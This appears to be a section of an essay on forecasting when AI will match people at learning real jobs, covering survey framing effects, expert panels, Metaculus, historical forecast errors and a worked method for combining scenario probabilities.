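Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives the dates for 2024. Some accounts give 2059 as the 2022 date for all tasks, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* originally reported a wait of 37 years. AI Impacts later changed its code and data cleaning slightly, which moved the date to 2060.

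Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. It is hard to think of AI news that would justify both changes. In 2023, the 50% date for all occupations was earlier than in 2016, but the 10% date was later.

The gap between the two columns makes little sense if respondents thought carefully about both questions, because an occupation consists of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether respondents really expect AI to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave jobs unautomated for generations. Another question in the 2023 survey suggests that they don't. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within 30 years of reaching high-level machine intelligence, yet the two headline dates imply that AI would take 69 years from the same milestone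 just to match people in every job.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The people asked about all occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver, and name one that they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named computing and mathematical jobs, which are close to their own. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may give a later date for all of them. Some respondents may also have been predicting adoption, despite being told not to.

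The date for all occupations also depends heavily on the fitted curves. In 2023, half of the respondents gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no opinion about anything after 2073. If one of them answered 3%, 11% and 40%, a gamma curve fitted to those points would reach 50% after about 61 years, in 2084, although the respondent never named a date. The survey's date of 2116 is 93 years ahead, so it relies on many such extrapolations. The date for all tasks, 2047, is less affected because it lies within the years that respondents considered.

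A forecaster who thinks the two questions describe the same event could average the answers. The 2023 curve for all occupations reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% in 2047. Averaging that with the 50% for all tasks by 2047 gives roughly a one-in-three chance by that year.

### The same event, 17 or 34 years away

A second framing effect appears even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts calls it fixed-probabilities framing when respondents supply the years, and fixed-years framing when they supply the probabilities. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for people who supplied years and 34 years away for people who supplied probabilities.

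A consistent person would give the same forecast whether asked for years or for probabilities. The first respondent in the worked example, who gave 15 years for a 50% chance, should answer 31%, 65% and 94% when asked about 10, 20 and 40 years. But people who are given the years tend to answer with lower probabilities than the other framing implies. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in their earlier surveys. They don't know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

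The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. Someone who trusted only one framing could report one of those years instead. The 17-year difference between them is larger than the 13 years by which the headline date moved between 2022 and 2023.

The change between surveys was still real. In 2023, even the framing that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. Changes between surveys that ask the same questions are more reliable than the dates, because a bias from the wording should affect each survey in about the same way. If the questions differ, we may learn very little about what respondents believe from a difference of ten or even twenty years between the forecast dates.

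Comparing results from different surveys can be misleading. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), a new copy of a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' later result of 2042 falls within that range, even though AI improved enormously between the two surveys. This doesn't show that expert opinion stayed the same, because the surveys used different samples and questions, and opinion within AI Impacts' own series moved by 19 years.

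### Who replies, and what averaging can fix

The 2024 survey had a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The result could change a great deal if the people who didn't reply think differently. Those who replied gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042. The figure for everyone would be 32% if the rest would have said 30% on average, and 68% if they would have said 70%.

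Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem in 2023. They kept the invitation vague about its subject so that people with strong views about the future of AI wouldn't be much more likely to reply. They first offered payment to one of two small groups, found that far more of that group responded, and then offered it to everyone. They also looked for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much. These are good precautions, but the opinions of people who never answered remain unknown.

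The researchers think the 2024 sample under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less at the six venues than they used to. These staff see new models before anyone else, but they have a financial interest in optimism about AI. Including more of them would probably make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

The headline date also depends on where respondents studied. In 2023, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points and nobody changed their mind, the headline date might move about two years earlier. Adding four venues in 2023 could also have shifted the date, but the researchers found very similar opinions among respondents from the original two conferences.

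Critics also object to averaging guesses from people with no special skill at forecasting. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research, not prediction, but reply that an average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't reduce errors that everyone shares because they read the same question. Surveying 2,778 people therefore doesn't reduce the framing effects.

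In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), Grace says she thinks people have underestimated the survey's reliability because of misunderstandings, and suggests that her group's very brief description of the 2022 survey may have contributed. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers and published his code, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so critics of the gamma curves can now try a different curve and see how much the forecast date changes.

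### What the surveys imply about learning

The survey milestones closest to learning on the job are the four that limit an AI's experience. In 2023, respondents gave each of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033. Grace and colleagues single out the Atari milestone as requiring substantial progress in sample efficiency. Respondents expected some other tasks to take longer than ten years, including wiring a new house (17 years) and solving famous open problems in mathematics (27 years).

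Forecasts for narrow tasks also changed much less than the broad ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later, while the date for all tasks together moved 13 years earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about AI in general than about the specific tasks it would have to do. That is a reason to distrust a large jump in the broad forecast, although a few difficult tasks could in principle determine when AI can do everything.

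In 2023, these researchers probably expected AI to pass Patel's six-month test later than 2033, because a game or a picture is much easier to learn than a job. They probably also expected it to pass before 2047, their date for all tasks, since that date includes physical work such as wiring houses, which the test doesn't require. But neither date is a strict limit, since AI could do every task well and still learn slowly.

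The 2024 answers are a poor guide to current opinion. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The respondents hadn't seen the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, and most of the public argument about continual learning hadn't happened yet. AI Impacts could easily fill the gap by putting the six-month test in its next survey, giving half of the respondents years and asking for probabilities, and doing the reverse for the other half.

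In a newer survey, conducted in October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers whether AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports that 52.4% thought it would, 19.4% thought present methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. With so few respondents, the 52.4% figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample was random, so it doesn't establish that most researchers hold this view.

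In the same survey, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have said this and also chosen one of those three answers (66 + 52.4 − 100). Some researchers apparently think, as Sutton does, that a missing method could arrive soon.

### Panels and forecasting sites

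AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median panel member gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

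The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The panel's median probability of that is 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%. By the same estimate, the overall chance reaches 50% some years later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

A dispute over one of the panel's earlier results shows why the exact question matters. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the question had asked members what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, not how likely each outcome was. If every member is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is close to zero.

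According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the panel's experts on 71% of the questions, while the leaders of the top AI companies expect far more than the median expert. The experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States in 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Those two figures concern adoption, so they give little information about when AI will learn as well as people do in real work.

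Metaculus gives much earlier dates than either survey. On 26 July 2026, its forecast was August 2028 for its easier AGI question, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, with about 1,900. The harder question's date is 18 years before the expert panel's 2050, but the two definitions are so different that we can't say how much of the gap is disagreement about AI. Metaculus requires only a few successful demonstrations, while the institute's definition requires a system to do well in hundreds of kinds of work. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so.

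The Metaculus date of October 2032 is close to Patel's 50% date for the six-month test. It doesn't confirm his forecast, because the Metaculus question doesn't require a system to learn a job.

Individual forecasters can change their dates within weeks, and in both directions. In 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to a later date, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting the "intelligence explosion" in 2027 "after all". Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 2040 for transformative AI in her 2022 update. In November 2026, she said that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was describing what a naive reading of that evidence would imply, not giving her median.

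These changes show that the large surveys are out of date, but readers shouldn't count each change as independent evidence. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world whose members share many premises that remain in dispute. Several of its best-known forecasters were also reacting to the same METR report on Anthropic. If five forecasters change their dates because of one report, someone who has already taken that report into account shouldn't change theirs again because the five did.

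### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as whether a bill will become law this year. Researchers can check this because the answers are known within months. There is little evidence of how well AI systems forecast distant events, or answer conditional questions such as whether AI will learn on the job by 2035 if companies stop building larger data centres in 2030. Researchers can't score a conditional forecast if the condition is never met.

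Judging forecasters by their records takes many settled questions. Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time, a forecaster who always says 30% will beat one who always says 20% by only 0.01 on average, but luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09 either way. It would take around 340 independent questions for the better forecaster's average lead to be twice as large as the typical effect of luck.

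No person or machine has a record like that in forecasting when AI will reach distant milestones. Skill at short-term questions may partly carry over, because both kinds of question require finding a sensible starting point and not overreacting to news. But forecasters can learn from frequent results on short-term questions, while a forecast about 2040 may not be resolved for 14 years.

An AI's forecast of human-level learning is also unlikely to be independent of the surveys. Models have trained on discussions of AI Impacts' results and Metaculus's dates, and a model with web access can look up the latest ones. If it answers 2032, it may be repeating a number that the forecaster has already counted. A forecaster can easily check a model by giving it the two framings from AI Impacts' surveys in separate sessions, without web access. If the time until its 50% date also doubles when it is given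 years instead of probabilities, its answer deserves no more trust than the researchers' answers.

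## Checking a forecast against the historical record

People have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. A forecaster can use them to see which way such predictions tend to miss, and by how much. But the record includes misses in both directions, so people can find support for either view. Those who think AI is overrated will remember that self-driving cars took longer than predicted, while those who think it is underrated will remember that AI improved at mathematics faster than predicted.

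### Scoring early and late forecasts by the same rule

A fair check starts with a list of forecasts chosen before anyone knew the outcomes. The 32 milestones in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues are a good example, because a critic who scores all of them can't leave out the ones that weaken their argument. Famous quotations are more useful for finding out why a forecast failed than for estimating how often forecasts fail, since many are famous because they were wrong.

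The next step is to write down the exact claim, including its date, its probability and what would count as success. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 50% chance of happening by a certain date, about half of them should not happen by then, so one such miss is weak evidence against a forecaster.

Errors in both directions can go on one scale:

error ratio = actual wait / forecast wait

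If someone expected an event in 10 years and it took 20, the ratio of the actual wait to the expected wait is 2, and the forecast date was too early. If it took 5 years, the ratio is 0.5 and the date was too late. For an event that still hasn't happened, the wait so far gives a minimum for the ratio.

Scoring a forecast too soon biases the result. In 2023, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI Impacts' 2022 survey and found nine milestones that AI had met sooner than respondents expected and none that it had met later. But the earliest 50% date in that survey was 2024, so none of the dates could yet have proved too early. The respondents still did badly, because they had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. They had even predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019.

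The result of the check also depends on the measure chosen. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the *AI 2027* team estimated progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. The first figure covers progress in general and the second only one part of it, so a critic could call the scenario too fast or too slow depending on which figure they quote.

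### Dates that came too early

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". Sixty-one years later, they still can't. He and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 39 years after that prediction. Simon and Newell had already built a program that proved theorems in logic, but recognising a face or tidying a kitchen, which most people find much easier, turned out to be much harder for computers.

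Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012), and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

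The clustering of forecasts around 20 years away is a reason to distrust any such date, because a forecaster who always answers "20 years" isn't responding to progress. Alexander found a milder version of this pattern in the AI Impacts surveys. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's date moved three years later. It would have moved about six years if respondents had given the same number of years both times.

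#### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton was arguably right about the narrow task of reading scans. In November 2017, a team at Stanford reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. But he was wrong about the job as a whole, since demand for radiologists has grown. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. The New York Times found that the Mayo Clinic employed 55%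 more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Part of the delay came from differences between hospitals. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia program on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data, and it did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. A radiologist who changes hospitals must also adjust to new machines and patients, but usually does so on the job.

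Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes supervising scans, performing procedures and talking to other doctors. A study of hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images. Mousa adds that regulators and insurers have been reluctant to accept programs that work without a doctor. Even if AI speeds up reading, employment may not fall, because doctors tend to order more scans when scans become quicker and cheaper.

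#### Self-driving cars

In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025, with a small number of cars in Austin and an employee in each one.

Convincing demonstrations of driverless cars came years before the general public could ride in them. Five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race in 2005. In 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel. Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, 15 years after the desert race and five after the ride in Austin. By February 2026, Waymo was giving over 400,000 paid rides a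 week in six American metropolitan areas. For comparison, Uber alone handled about 270 million trips a week worldwide in late 2025.

Much of the time went on rare events. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse:

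ln(20) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are more common, and from simulation, but neither replaces driving on real streets.

Serious accidents can also lead regulators to suspend a company's permission to operate. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service the next year. Waymo has expanded one city at a time, which gives it a chance to find local problems before they affect a large fleet.

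### Dates that came too late

One of the 2016 milestones required a program to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, with no knowledge of particular games. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. A new group of researchers, surveyed five to six months before the announcement, expected it to take until 2024.

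The 2033 date depends partly on how one averages the answers. Zhang and colleagues took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that set a respondent's curve. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves and got 8.8 years, or early 2025. By that method, the forecast was five years too late rather than almost 14.

More recent forecasts of test scores were off by less time, but they also underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025 and where he was more optimistic than most members. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score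 of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI scored 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it might partly slow down again. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as similar to one from 2% to 4%. On a test where scores keep doubling, a model that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to go later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

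The largest miss was on unsolved mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing problem was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The 2023 estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, so the predicted date moved about four years later shortly before the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, with a median expert forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

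On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled", but is in no hurry to finish its review. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Cambridge team then found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper, though according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team's leader thinks the code probably contains a solution. OpenAI's claim still lacks full independent confirmation.

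A later result is better supported. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof while working with Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

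A strict judge could still object that the AI didn't solve the problem alone, because Alpöge worked with it. Credit for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI in its headline, but its summary refers to "Mathematicians at OpenAI". These disputes might move the date of the event by months or a few years, but they are unlikely to move it to 2054.

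| Forecast | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, machines that do any human work | 20 years | Over 61 years | Over 3 |
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | 10 years | 39 years | 3.9 |
| Hinton, radiologists' whole job | 5 years | At least 10 years | At least 2 |
| Brin, driverless rides for ordinary people | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| 2016 survey, all Atari games (averaged curves) | 8.8 years | 3.8 years | 0.4 |
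| 2016 survey, all Atari games (median curve) | 17.5 years | 3.8 years | 0.2 |
| 2024 survey, unsolved maths problem | 29 years | Under 2 years | 0.07 |

The first four forecasts in the table each come from one person or a pair of people, while the survey dates are those with an estimated 50% probability of arrival by then. The table therefore shows how large forecasting errors can be, but not that individuals are more optimistic than surveys.

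### Scoring complete lists

AI met the 2016 poker milestone early, as it did the Atari one. Respondents had expected a program to beat top poker players by the middle of 2021, and one did so in July 2019. Someone who knew only these two results would conclude that the respondents had been too cautious.

Milestones that are met early are the first to appear in the record. Rather than judging the forecasts by those alone, Zhang and colleagues added up the probabilities for every milestone. If ten forecasts each give a 30% chance by a certain date, about three of the events should have happened by then. The 2016 answers implied that AI would meet 3.9 milestones by the start of 2022, with a 95% range from one to seven, and it had met two. The respondents had therefore expected slightly too much progress, but the result was within the range. Because the range is wide, this check could only have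 detected a large bias.

Judges can disagree about whether a milestone has been met, even when the milestones were fixed in advance. Alexander scored the same list in 2023 and counted six forecasts as too early and six as too late. He counted Atari as unmet, perhaps because the milestone says "all Atari games" and Agent57 played a standard set of 57.

Two reviews cover much more recent forecasts. Todd's October 2026 review looks back over 18 months. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. The table shows the median forecasts from that survey and the typical forecasts that Todd reports.

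| Measure | Forecast | Result | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
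| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% by the end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Epoch AI |
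| GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet | Todd |

Epoch AI's forecasters predicted 2025 test scores well on average, but some of them answered after a large jump in one of the scores. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that among people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median FrontierMath forecast was already too low by the end of 2024. The announcement raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and later respondents could base their forecasts on the higher figure. The forecasters were also unusual, since half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half forecast the scores no better than those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores are therefore weak evidence that someone's date for human-level learning is right.

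Revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have overcorrected by forecasting $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

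The wider economy has behaved as most forecasters expected. AI revenue can be high while effects on employment remain small, because a company can buy AI subscriptions in a day but may need years to reorganise its staff around them.

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI needs some caution, because he wrote it before the end of 2026. Until that date arrives, events can show that a forecast for it was too low but not that it was too high. Alexander had the same problem with the 2022 survey, though it doesn't affect the results for 2025. Todd also found that AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

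### Where the pattern holds and where it fails

These cases suggest that forecasts predict dates that are too late for tasks that AI can easily repeat and a computer can check, and too early for work that depends on the physical world or on institutions. Open Philanthropy tested a similar idea on Metaculus forecasts that it had commissioned in 2019. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of AI papers, but showed no bias in either direction across all the questions together.

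This evidence supports the first half of the pattern better than the second. Counts of papers aren't physical or institutional tasks, and one of the computing measures covered supercomputers that mostly don't run AI. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

Respondents to the 2016 survey expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about the start of 2022, and to assemble any LEGO set by late 2024. Neither had happened when Alexander checked in 2023, and no robot appears to have clearly met either standard since. The respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a maths contest for students, around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student got 90.

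Several cases don't fit, however:

- Chess is as repeatable and checkable as a task can be, and Simon and Newell were 29 years too early.
- Respondents in 2016 gave AI about three years to beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about catapulting birds at towers. It still hadn't done so in 2023. Alexander found that respondents in both surveys expected this milestone soonest.
- On SWE-bench Verified, which software scores automatically, forecasters expected more progress than happened.
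- Revenue depends on institutions, but it grew much faster than forecast.

The Angry Birds case may reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of the task. Perhaps no leading laboratory has tried it. The 2016 survey asked what was feasible, not what had been done. Zhang and colleagues changed the wording in 2019 to "achieved and made public" because that is easier to judge, but under the new wording a lack of interest in a task can be mistaken for an inability to do it.

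Judging from chess, easy checking helps only when developers also have a method that turns more attempts into more skill, and enough computing power to use it. A computer could check a chess game in 1958, but it couldn't play enough games or look far enough ahead.

### What the cases imply for learning on the job

The most relevant comparison in the 2016 survey is between two Atari milestones. The first set no limit on practice, and AI met it about five years earlier than the averaged forecast. To pass the human benchmark on every game, Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play at normal speed. The second milestone allowed only 20 minutes of practice. Respondents expected AI to meet it by about the start of 2023, but almost four years later, no one has shown that AI has done so.

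The same respondents, in the same survey, forecast two milestones on the same games and erred in opposite directions. Developers met the first milestone by training AI on far more experience than a person could have, which neither the second milestone nor the 50-workplace trial allows. The long list of benchmarks that AI beat early is therefore weaker evidence for an early date than it looks, because most of them set no limit on training.

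One missed date is weak evidence. Researchers have mostly tested programs on two hours of Atari play, so the 20-minute milestone may be another that nobody has tried to reach. Results on the other milestones that limit experience are mixed. Respondents expected AI to reach the new-game milestone in late 2028, and GPT-6 Astra already does something close to it for turn-based puzzles. They expected AI to recognise a new object from one picture by late 2025, which it probably can. They didn't expect AI to meet the 50,000-game limit for Go until about 2034.

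History suggests that AI will master the parts of office work that it can practice in training, such as spreadsheets, sooner than most people expect, but that it may take longer to learn how a particular company works. The same gap appeared in radiology, where AI matched doctors on a well-defined test within about a year of Hinton's forecast but still hasn't taken over the job.

Forecasts of adoption should allow for a further delay between demonstration and use. The delay will probably be shorter than for self-driving cars, since a company can install software without building a fleet. But an employer who fears rare, expensive mistakes will still want a long track record before leaving an AI unsupervised.

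The historical record is a stronger reason to widen a forecast of feasibility than to shift it earlier or later. Patel's 50% date of 2032 was about seven years away when he gave it. If he was wrong by a factor of two, the event would come in late 2028 or in 2039, and that error would be modest compared with those in the table of old forecasts. Most people don't allow for errors of that size. When Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure of, the answers to one question were so narrow and so far apart that no outcome could make more than half of them right.

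## Combining the evidence into a probability for each date

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will pass Patel's six-month test in 2029 if present methods suffice, in 2032 if it needs a new method, and in 2080 if there are deeper obstacles. If the forecaster gives these scenarios probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%, the weighted average of the three dates is about 2041. That date is misleading because AI doesn't pass the test around 2041 in any of the scenarios. Changing 2080 to 2180 would move the average 20 years later, although it would hardly affect what anyone should expect in the next decade. If the third date were "never", the average could not be calculated.

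Forecasters should average probabilities instead. They choose a date, estimate the chance that the event happens by then in each scenario, multiply each chance by the scenario's weight, and add the results:

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*t*)

Here *w* is the weight of a scenario, and *F*(*t*) is the chance that AI will learn as well as people do in real work by the end of year *t*. The weights add up to 100%.

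### The six-month test by the end of 2032

In this example, the event happens when a system exists that would pass the 50-workplace trial. All the inputs are invented.

In the first scenario, longer context windows, better notes and more training are enough. The chance that AI learns as well as people do in real work by the end of 2032 is then 85%, which leaves some room for slow progress or high costs. In the second, AI needs a new method, and each year there is a 12% chance that researchers find one and build a working system with it. The chance that they fail six years in a row is 0.88⁶, or 46%, so the chance that they succeed by the end of 2032 is 54%. In the third, AI needs several new ideas or years of experiments in real workplaces, and the chance is 10%.

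| Scenario | Chance by end of 2032 | First weights | Points added | Second weights | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods suffice | 85% | 35% | 30 | 15% | 13 |
| AI needs a new method | 54% | 45% | 24 | 45% | 24 |
| Deeper obstacles | 10% | 20% | 2 | 40% | 4 |
| Total | | | 56% | | 41% |

Moving 20 points of weight from the first scenario to the third lowers the total from 56% to 41%. Moving them to the second scenario instead would lower it only to 50%. In this example, whether AI needs a new method, which Lambert and Patel disagree about, affects the total less than whether one new method would be enough.

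Halving the yearly chance of a new method to 6% would lower the total from 56% to 46%. If finding the method and turning it into a working system took an extra year, only five years would count, and the total would be 53%.

The yearly chance could be higher if AI speeds up research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If the yearly chance rose to 25% from 2029, the total would be 66%. But better pretraining wouldn't necessarily give models a way to learn after release. It might instead make the first scenario more likely. Pachocki points out that new abilities have appeared unexpectedly as prediction improved, including GPT-3's ability to learn a task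 from a few examples in its prompt, and he says OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will come next.

Repeating the calculation for other years gives a full forecast. The second and fourth columns are invented, like the other inputs, and the third is calculated from the 12% yearly chance.

| By the end of | Present methods suffice | New method | Deeper obstacles | Total, first weights | Total, second weights |
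|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 23% | 1% | 23% | 16% |
| 2030 | 65% | 40% | 4% | 42% | 29% |
| 2032 | 85% | 54% | 10% | 56% | 41% |
| 2035 | 93% | 68% | 15% | 66% | 51% |
| 2040 | 97% | 83% | 25% | 76% | 62% |

With the first weights, the combined probability reaches 50% early in 2032 but doesn't reach 90% until about 2080, when the third scenario's own probability reaches 50%. With the second weights, the combined probability reaches 50% late in 2035.

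The most likely year is much earlier than the 50% point. With the first weights, the total rises by about 11 percentage points a year in 2027 and 2028, but by only 7 a year in 2031 and 2032. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Comparing that scenario's dates with other people's medians therefore makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

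### Updating on new evidence

Forecasters can update with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the event is near / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

A forecast of 56% that the event will happen by the end of 2032 gives odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The odds double to 2.55, a probability of about 72%, after evidence that is twice as likely if the event happens by then as if it doesn't.

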